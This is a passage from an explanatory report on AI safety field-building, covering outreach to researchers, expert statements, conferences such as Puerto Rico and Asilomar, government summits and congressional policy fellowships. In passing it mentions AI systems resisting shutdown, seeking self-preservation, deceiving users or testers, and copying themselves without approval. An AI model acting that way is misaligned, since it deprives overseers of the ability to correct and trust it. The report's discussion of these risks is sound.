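Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That would be an excellent result for about a hundred hours of conversation, but participants were reporting to the project that had interviewed and paid them, there was no comparison group, and a new action could be quite small. The sample was also young, with a median age of about 30, and included 38 doctoral students and only three full professors. The interviews are therefore better evidence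 about people starting research careers than about senior academics.

Gates and Collin Burns then ran a pilot study of introductory texts and talks, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022). About 28 conference authors went through the same eight items in a set order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical material by machine learning researchers. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change in kind as they grow, and their least favourite was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the danger that AI systems might seek power. They complained about philosophy and speculation, and wanted more experimental evidence.

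Readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely discuss existential risk, so researchers may have rated them highly because they contained little to disagree with. The ratings didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. One reader suspected that status explained much of the result, and suggested putting famous researchers' names on the unpopular texts to test this. Gates's own talk came second in the ranking, and the participants probably knew that Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them, though Gates thought this made little difference.

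The comments on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* also raised an ethical objection. When one reader suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas and letting researchers work out the implications, another was alarmed that field-builders might choose arguments because they were convincing instead of true. The first reader replied that directing people's attention to a topic leaves them freer to reach their own conclusions than pressing a conclusion on them. This is a good defence if field-builders also say what they believe when asked.

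Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether reading a short passage changes people's minds. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

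Field also found that experts' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group knew less about AI safety. In the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like survival and resources. Field suggests that much scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

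His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who were already worried may have read more about the subject. The sample also includes safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, who would both know the term and be worried.

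An hour's conversation may persuade a researcher more effectively than five minutes of reading because the researcher can raise an objection and get an answer. Gates and Field used measures too different for their results to show whether it does, but the comparison is worth testing directly.

### Giving researchers something to work on

Researchers who were interested in alignment often asked Gates for concrete problems that suited their skills. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, was an early attempt to provide some. It describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it was told only to clean, or covers its camera so it can't see any mess. A researcher could study such failures without accepting any claim about extinction. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) provided problems of this kind for newer systems.

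Grants give researchers another reason to work on these problems. The Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million to 37 projects in 2015, and in 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy launched a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems. Such grants reach professors who would never attend a retreat, and pay for the students who do much of the work. Funders pay out prizes only if someone produces a good entry, but prizes favour people who can afford to work unpaid until the winners are announced. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, offered $250,000 in prizes for new ways to measure the safety of AI systems.

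Workshops such as FAR.AI's let researchers question safety specialists in person. University courses reach doctoral students while they are still choosing a subject, and a professor who teaches the material must also learn it. All these methods let researchers keep their jobs and their standing, which makes the change easier than joining a new organisation.

Field-builders have also tried to show that respected people share their concern. In 2015, when newspapers mostly quoted Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking on the subject, *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) drew attention to a list compiled by the blogger Scott Alexander. He included only prestigious AI researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or rapid progress towards very intelligent machines, so the list could show that such researchers existed but not how common they were.

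### Hinton, Bengio and the Statement on AI Risk

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio became the most prominent scientists to warn about the dangers of AI.

Hinton and Bengio had both heard the arguments years before. In 2015 the New Yorker reported a conversation in which Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he continued his research if he expected people to misuse it. Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He did not expect machines to match human intelligence before 2070. In 2019 Bengio joined a public Facebook debate in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued with LeCun about whether advanced systems would resist being switched off.

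Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had been trying to make computers learn more like brains, and had come to suspect that digital systems learned better. Thousands of copies of a model can each study different data and then share what they have learned, which people can do only slowly, through language. Bengio told the US Senate that July that ChatGPT and similar systems had surprised him. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years or decades.

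Both men signed the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, a request that many researchers worried about AI did not support. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the signatories of the Statement included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind.

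The Statement made it much harder to dismiss the concern as ignorance of how AI works. Its effect on policy is less clear. Britain announced the first international summit on AI safety about a week later, but the prime minister had met the heads of three labs to discuss the risks before the Statement came out. The typical researcher did not immediately become more worried. In AI Impacts' third survey, carried out that October, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as in 2022.

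The signatures of company leaders also made some people suspicious, since calling a product dangerously powerful is a way of advertising it. Hinton was more credible because he had given up his job, as Jacob Coxon did in 2026. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that after Coxon resigned, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of AI irreversibly. The non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with 12 current and former lab employees. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

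### Did outreach or AI progress change their minds?

AI progress probably did more to change researchers' views than outreach. Hinton and Bengio already knew the arguments and changed their positions when the technology advanced faster than they had expected. The surveys show a similar pattern for the date by which researchers give machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people:

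| Survey | Median date | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The date changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The estimate of risk rose later. Opinion about risk may have shifted more gradually than the median did, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The dates also depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation, the median date was 2098.

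Outreach still seems to have had some effect of its own. Gates finished the interviews and most or all of the follow-up before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can't explain why half of the participants reported a lasting change. The effects of outreach and AI progress may also depend on each other. In Gates's interviews, people who accepted the arguments about risk were very likely to believe that advanced AI would eventually arrive, and those who doubted this often saw no reason to discuss the risk. When a surprising new system removes that doubt, researchers who have already heard the arguments can apply them.

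Neither AI progress nor argument persuades everyone. LeCun saw the same progress and debated the same arguments, and Field still cites him as putting the chance of catastrophe below 1%.

### A new label for the same work

Outreach that avoids talk of extinction may bring in researchers who adopt the term "AI safety" without sharing the concern about extinction. Someone who studies how image classifiers handle blurred photographs can call the project safety research and win a safety grant without changing the research. The number of conference papers on safety has grown far faster than the number of organisations devoted to it. Relabelling of existing work could explain this difference, but so could real interest in safety.

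Defenders reply that motives matter less than results. A method for detecting when a model deceives its users is useful even if its inventor only wanted a publication. This is convincing when the problem is well defined and others can check the answer, but less so when researchers have to choose what to study. Someone who does not worry about losing control of AI has little reason to prefer problems that matter only if that happens. Gates identified this as a central disagreement over how to approach researchers. Funders can reduce the problem by specifying the question they want answered, but fewer people will apply.

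### Did early advocates alienate academics?

Early advocates of AI safety often wrote for blogs instead of journals, argued from thought experiments and had little experience of building AI systems. Some academics were dismissive. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known machine learning researchers, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The complaints in Gates and Burns's study suggest that the advocates' style put people off, and an anonymous reader concluded that the texts insiders find most natural can be counterproductive. Field found that the safety researchers in his study knew slightly less about technical machine learning than other experts did, which gives some basis for the complaint about inexperience.

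The early advocates could reply that few academics were willing to discuss the subject, and that thought experiments were all anyone had before capable systems existed. Any damage seems to have been temporary, since the main conferences now accept many safety papers. Researchers can now study deception or attempts to escape oversight in real models, and these studies meet the demand for evidence better than a more tactful essay would.

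### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Other researchers understand the arguments but think the field has its priorities wrong. Scientific American describes critics who say speculation about the future draws research and regulation away from discrimination, invasion of privacy and the treatment of workers. They see the prestige of people like Hinton as part of the problem, because it attracts attention that people already harmed by AI cannot get.

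Many researchers worry about both immediate harms and existential risk. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran experiments with more than 10,000 members of the public in Britain and the United States, and found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms.

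These findings are good evidence against the claim that people can worry about only one thing, but they do not show how governments and funders divide their money or how professors divide their time. A professor who moves three students from studying biased hiring software to studying whether models deceive their testers gives up some of the first kind of research for the second, and the case for doing so depends on how likely and how near the larger danger is. Less is given up when the work serves both purposes, as when researchers find out why a model gives a false account of its own reasoning.

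## Which conferences shaped the field, and how?

Field-builders have often used conferences to persuade established researchers to take AI safety seriously. At a good conference, scientists may discover that colleagues they respect share their unspoken worries. Participants may also write a statement for others to sign, attract a donor, meet future collaborators, or talk to opponents they usually avoid. The evidence of influence is strongest for the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, which was followed within weeks by a large donation and a grants programme. Later meetings were often bigger and more official, but their effects are harder to identify.

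### Puerto Rico, January 2015

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit founded the year before, brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to San Juan for a long weekend. The meeting had standing in computer science because its organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The caption of the group photograph in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 79 people, including Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, as well as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings many academics had ignored.

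The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody would share a participant's statements without permission. They didn't make the conference public until it was over, according to the forum post *Slides online from The Future of AI*. They scheduled the most contentious subject, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, between more familiar sessions on jobs and on law. Each full day had more than two hours after lunch for free time and small discussions on the beach. The privacy probably helped, since professors could take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously without their remarks appearing in the press.

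An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories. Their support made the concern more respectable, but the letter was easy to sign. Losing control of advanced AI was only one item in the long list of research topics it linked to.

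Open Philanthropy's staff, then still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that they did not know how many of the letter's signatories meant to endorse research on loss of control. They saw reason for concern either way. If the signatories did mean to endorse it, experts took the danger seriously, and if they didn't, experts were failing to examine it. The second half of this argument is weak, because people often sign a letter for its main point without weighing every item in an attachment.

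### What the money paid for

On 15 January, less than two weeks after the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Donors rarely tie a gift so directly to a text, but the quotation comes from the gift's announcement, where a flattering explanation is to be expected. Musk also needed little persuading about the risk, since he was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) and had warned about AI in public. The conference and the letter probably convinced him that there were mainstream scientists worth funding.

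Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and the institute chose 37 projects. Three of these developed ways for AI systems to learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of human control over weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. Another grant supported AI Impacts, which conducted the surveys of AI researchers.

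The Puerto Rico conference also affected Open Philanthropy. Its staff had been investigating why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments about AI risk. They paused this work when they heard about the conference, attended, and made AI risk a priority in March 2015. When Musk's money could not cover all the good proposals, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Given how much it later spent on the field, its decision may have mattered more than Musk's gift. But it had been discussing the subject for years and might have reached the same conclusion a little later without the conference.

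In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy is unusually candid about the problems with a grant programme it helped fund. The institute told finalists that a request for $100,000 was much more likely to succeed than one for $250,000. Some researchers then found the likely award too small to justify the paperwork, and several strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little on deep learning, the method behind almost all of today's advanced AI. It also thought some projects would have found funding elsewhere. It still valued the programme as the first to invite mainstream academics to apply for grants in AI safety.

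Critics point out that such meetings can also help people start AI companies. Musk and Sutskever helped found OpenAI eleven months after the Puerto Rico conference, and Dario Amodei, who reviewed grant applications for Open Philanthropy, later co-founded Anthropic. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the conference and OpenAI's founding under the same year, but the order of events does not show that one led to the other.

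### Asilomar, January 2017

Two years later the institute brought more than 100 people to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to see whether they could agree on how AI should develop. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles, and revised the list after surveying the invitees. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the principles and added new ones, sometimes producing several versions of a single principle. Everyone then voted on each version, and the organisers kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

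Even with 90% support for each principle, far fewer than 90% of participants may have accepted all 23. If exactly 10% had rejected each one, and the objections were unrelated, only 0.9²³, or about 9%, would have accepted the whole list. The real share was surely higher, because the same people tend to object repeatedly and some principles may have passed unanimously. But the procedure favoured wording that people could read in different ways. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed despite his concerns about a principle against assuming any upper limit on what AI might do. He thought it distracted from job losses and terrorism and implied that superhuman AI was close.

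Some principles were specific enough to be awkward for companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and for strict controls on systems that improve themselves. The principles now have 5,720 signatures. Signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio and Musk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

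California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, in a resolution that imposed no duties (California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) gives the votes). In 2023 its lower house voted 74 to 0 to renew the endorsement. The resolution then went to a Senate committee, the last step listed in California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). Such an easy vote suggests that the principles threatened nobody. California regulated the developers of the most powerful models in 2025, through a statute rather than a resolution.

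One participant, the philosopher Patrick Lin, defended voluntary principles in an interview with Gizmodo. He pointed out that the United States had never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines but had mostly followed it "so far", because breaking such a strong norm would have serious consequences. In 2024, however, the United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, told Gizmodo that vague principles were useful at an early stage because they got developers thinking about benefit at all. But nobody was responsible for enforcing or updating the principles.

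In March 2023, the institute quoted one of the principles in a letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause. None of the leading companies paused, including those whose leaders had endorsed the principles.

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares the meeting with a more famous one held at the same place in 1975, when about 140 people, mainly molecular biologists, met to set safety rules for moving genes between organisms. Scientists had already agreed to suspend the riskier experiments, and a year later the National Institutes of Health made the recommendations conditions for funding. The AI principles were not accompanied by a suspension, and there was no public funder to impose them.

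Blue and Hogan object to both meetings because the people who stood to gain from a technology decided which of its risks deserved attention, and the public could only react. They add that even biologists doubted the model by 2000, when a follow-up meeting concluded that commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Their criticism of who had a say in 2017 is fair. It is much less clear whether the principles delayed regulation, because few governments were planning to regulate advanced AI at the time.

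The format is still in use. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) report in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* that more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss AI in those two fields. This time the conference secretariat adopted the principles itself, based on the discussions.

### The government summits

By 2023 governments were holding meetings of their own. Britain invited about 150 people to Bletchley Park that November, and three more summits followed:

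| Date and place | Name | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration that mentioned possible catastrophic harm |
| May 2024, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| February 2025, Paris | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the US and Britain refused |
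| February 2026, New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | A declaration centred on access to AI and its economic benefits |

The Bletchley summit's most lasting product is the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned there and Bengio led. The summit's role in creating Britain's AI Safety Institute is less certain. The prime minister announced the institute a week before the summit, and it grew out of an existing task force, so the summit may mainly have given officials a deadline.

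At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a framework explaining which risks would be intolerable and what they would do to avoid them. EA Crux Project's *International AI Safety Summits*, an unofficial wiki, lists 17 companies that signed, 11 of which have published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the summit, so they should be left out of any estimate of its effect. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, just at the deadline. That timing is good evidence that the summit led them to publish, though a published framework can still be weak.

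The summits' changing names show why people who care about safety were disappointed. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Defenders of the broader agenda reply that many countries will not send ministers to discuss a catastrophe they consider remote, and that these countries have a legitimate interest in who benefits from AI. The scientific report and several of the government institutes have continued, so safety work no longer depends on each summit's agenda.

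Few of the commitments made at the summits are enforceable, and a treaty would not necessarily fix that. Carnegie Endowment (2024) criticised the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI for describing states' duties so vaguely that enforcement was in doubt.

### Meetings among scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together a few dozen senior researchers and policy experts from China and the West. They began in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao have been among the conveners. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. These were more specific than anything governments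 had signed at Bletchley, but they did not bind any government. The main benefit of the meetings may be the contacts they create between scientists in rival countries.

More than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, met in Singapore in April 2025 to discuss which safety problems needed research. Their document, the Singapore Consensus, divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Rivals can agree on a research agenda more easily than on limits, because better tests of dangerous behaviour help everyone and nobody has to slow down. A funder could check the document's influence by counting new projects on the topics it lists, though many of those topics were already popular.

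FAR.AI's alignment workshops aim only to get machine learning researchers and safety specialists talking. The first was in San Francisco in February 2023, and FAR.AI has since held several alongside major conferences, including in New Orleans, Vienna and Singapore. Professors already in town for a conference need only a day or two more to attend. The workshops' results would show up in new collaborations and students who change topics, since no one writes a declaration.

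The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found, is trying to bring the AI safety and AI ethics communities together. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, days before the summit there, and a second a year later. Researchers can submit papers, as at an ordinary academic conference, which lets people without connections take part. Two meetings have probably not changed much between communities that seldom collaborate, but joint papers by people who met there would be a good sign.

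### Opponents and introductions

The Curve, first held in Berkeley in November 2024, invites both people who fear advanced AI and people who think those fears are exaggerated or want faster progress. Participants don't have to negotiate a joint statement, so they can disagree in public and still socialize. A meeting like this could stop opponents from misrepresenting each other even if nobody changes sides, which would be useful now that AI safety is a partisan issue in the United States.

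The Curve's history is evidence that one meeting can lead to another. Its founder, Rachel Weinberg, told Asya Bergal that she met an organiser at the Impact Generator workshops and through her helped to run a conference called Future Forum. Seeing that conference come together at short notice later inspired her to start The Curve. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also reports that 38 of 329 respondents (12%) to Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named the effective altruism movement's EA Global and EAGx conferences among the four main influences on their careers. The true share could be lower, because Coefficient Giving funds those conferences and found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating.

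The organisers of most of the influential meetings chose their guests. The Future of Life Institute describes its conferences as "invite-only" in its profile of the *Asilomar AI Principles*, and argues that meetings of experts improve common understanding. A small, private meeting makes candour easier, and the Puerto Rico conference might have failed with reporters in the room. But an invitation-only meeting is a poor basis for principles meant to govern everyone, because the organisers can leave out the people most likely to object. Organisers who want to speak for a wider public could publish how they chose the guests and let others comment on a draft before the vote.

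## How are people trained and placed for AI policy work?

Aides, civil servants and think-tank researchers draft most AI rules, but few of them know much about AI. Field-builders have tried to fill this gap with fellowships that teach people with technical knowledge how government works and often pay their salaries while they work in it. Supporters say that legislators would otherwise depend on company lobbyists. Critics say the fellowships let rich donors put their own people inside government.

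### How policy work differs from research

A Senate aide who improves a clause in a bill gets no byline to show an employer, unlike a researcher who publishes a paper, and the funders of the aide's training usually can't tell whether the clause would have changed anyway. Policy jobs are also less secure, because an aide may lose a job when a senator loses an election, and a new president replaces thousands of appointees. Many posts in defence and intelligence require a security clearance, which can take months and which foreigners can rarely get.

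Technical ability counts for less in policy work than in a laboratory. Victoria Houed, a technologist who spent a year in the House Speaker's office, says in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that leadership rank, committee and length of service all matter more in Congress than good ideas. Schneider, after talking to two people who run policy programmes, similarly concludes in *Doing Big Things in Policy* that immersion and coalition-building help more in policy work than academic brilliance does.

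An aide also needs a politician's trust, and the field's roots in effective altruism make that trust harder to win from Republicans. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. Yet technical talent in Congress is scarce "especially on the right", according to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

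### The routes in

Some newcomers start with a short research fellowship. GovAI, a research institute that began in Oxford, runs seasonal rounds in which each fellow completes an AI governance project with an expert's guidance. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a Washington round from June to August, in which some fellows worked on subjects entirely new to them. IAPS, which drew thousands of applications for one round but only a few qualified candidates to help run it, also offers a three-month fellowship. These programmes give people a piece of work to show a think tank, but they still have to get into government on their own.

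The Horizon Institute for Public Service helps people with technical knowledge move into policy work. In 2019 its director, Remco Zwetsloot, was recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Many applicants knew the technology but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. He explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought this was a waste, but found few programmes that would train technical people in policy.

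Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, give references, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. Those who get in train part-time and online from January to March while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting specialists. In April and May they approach the offices they want to join, and Horizon helps with introductions and interviews. Most start in the summer. Horizon pays them, and the host office decides what they work on.

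Junior fellows earn a base salary of $78,000 and can be placed only at think tanks, for six months. People with at least three years' relevant experience or a doctorate earn $130,000 and stay for a year, which may be followed by a second term. A new senior level pays $190,000 or more. In 2023, when the standard salary was $105,000, Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that the programme attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. The higher salaries make that more likely, though a technologist could still earn much more at a frontier lab.

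In an advert for a job starting in 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said more than 80 fellows had taken up placements since 2022 and that it was training 35 more, its largest cohort. Nearly every fellow finds a host, though Horizon selects its fellows before the matching begins.

TechCongress, the programme that sent Houed to the Speaker's office, recruits for technology policy in general. It has placed about 140 people in congressional offices since 2016, and its *Where They're Serving* announces 15 more for 2026, who will advise on subjects including AI, cybersecurity and export controls. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that the founder, Travis Moore, was a House aide working on a cybersecurity bill when he found that nobody in Congress could answer his questions. He had to ask a big technology company, which made him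 "deeply uncomfortable".

Moore said that two-thirds of his fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third can, because offices are short of money. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its first 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff. Others move to agencies or non-profits.

The Foundation for American Innovation doesn't need to place the people it trains, because its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship teaches mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration. Henry Manne's course similarly taught federal judges. Such a programme can't add a computer scientist to an office, but its students already have their employers' trust.

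Other governments rely less on charities. Britain's technology department runs fellowships that bring people from industry into the public sector for a year. Its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is exempt from civil service pay limits so that it can compete for specialists. Germany's parliament has its own technology assessment office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. Congress closed its equivalent, the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced about 750 reports in 23 years, in the 1990s.

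### Politico's charge of hidden influence

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, acting through Horizon, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries.

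Politico also examined think tanks' funding. Open Philanthropy had given CSET nearly $100 million since 2019, and in spring 2023 it gave RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government, $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the document wasn't final and that no funder could influence its analysis.

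One critic, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the focus on extinction would distract Congress from present harms. She also argued that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because only large companies could cope with it. Open Philanthropy had close ties to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, complained about disclosure and asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation.

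Zwetsloot answered that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not select fellows for their views on AI risk and did not steer them to particular offices. He later told the Chronicle that Horizon turned down donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in the first round, before Horizon became a separate organisation. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that licensing would help the big labs, saying such rules would burden the largest developers but not smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

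Some of the evidence counts against Horizon. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though they need not hold any particular worldview. This shows what the funder hoped for but doesn't prove that candidates were tested for their beliefs. Levine would not give the total spent on fellows, and Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

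Other parts of the charge are weaker. Horizon listed its fellows and their employers on its website, where Politico's reporters found much of their information. The article gives no example of a fellow pushing an office towards a policy the senator didn't want. Senator Todd Young's office said his fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Talk of a takeover also looks exaggerated three years later, since Congress has not passed the licensing scheme.

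The suspicion of profit-seeking was always the least convincing part of the criticism, because a billionaire has easier ways to get richer than training Senate aides. Skaggs's objection doesn't depend on profit. A donor with strong beliefs about AI can also gain from having sympathetic people in Senate offices, and voters have an interest in knowing about it. Stretton would keep fellows from working on any subject where their funder has a policy interest, but an AI specialist who can't work on AI is of little use to a senator. Full disclosure of donors would address more of the problem with fewer drawbacks.

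Public filings show that Horizon has more than one funder, but they don't identify who supplied almost half of the recorded money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles American tax records, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million, or 39% of the total. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whose names need not appear in the filings.

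### Who pays for the other fellows?

Congress had relied on outside fellows for decades. Two months after the first article, Bordelon reported that AI companies were helping to pay for a new group of six fellows, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. Some of the six joined the same Senate offices as Horizon's fellows, and Horizon gave $150,000 to help start the programme.

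| Fellowship | Who paid | Limits on the funders |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first, later a wider group of donors | Horizon chooses the fellows and says it refuses money meant to influence specific policies |
| AAAS AI cohort, 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave about 35%; foundations, non-profits and individuals gave the rest | AAAS said the companies could not choose fellows or their offices |
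| TechCongress | LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at first, later foundations such as Knight and Ford | No company money; wary of applicants who want to work only on AI |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | Two technology fellowships "presented by" Google and Facebook | The companies said they had no say in who was chosen or where they worked |

Horizon compares favorably with the fellowships that had company sponsors, but unfavorably with TechCongress. As sponsors, Nvidia and OpenAI had a direct interest because Congress was considering regulating Nvidia's chips and OpenAI's models. Like Horizon, TechCongress took a technology billionaire's money at the start, but it later gave up corporate funding and kept its remit broad. Horizon could easily have ruled out corporate funding too. Keeping a broad remit would have been harder because its donors were paying for expertise in AI and biotechnology.

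Companies have other ways of reaching the same staff. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and others, which wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Transformer puts Meta's 2025 lobbying spending at $26 million and Google's at $16.5 million. Meta's total is almost as much as all the grants on record to Horizon over three years. Supporters of fellowships reasonably conclude that an office without its own expert will hear mostly from companies. Raji saw a similar imbalance between Open Philanthropy's network and the civil rights groups that shared her concerns, which had far less money and organisation.

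### New critics in 2025 and 2026

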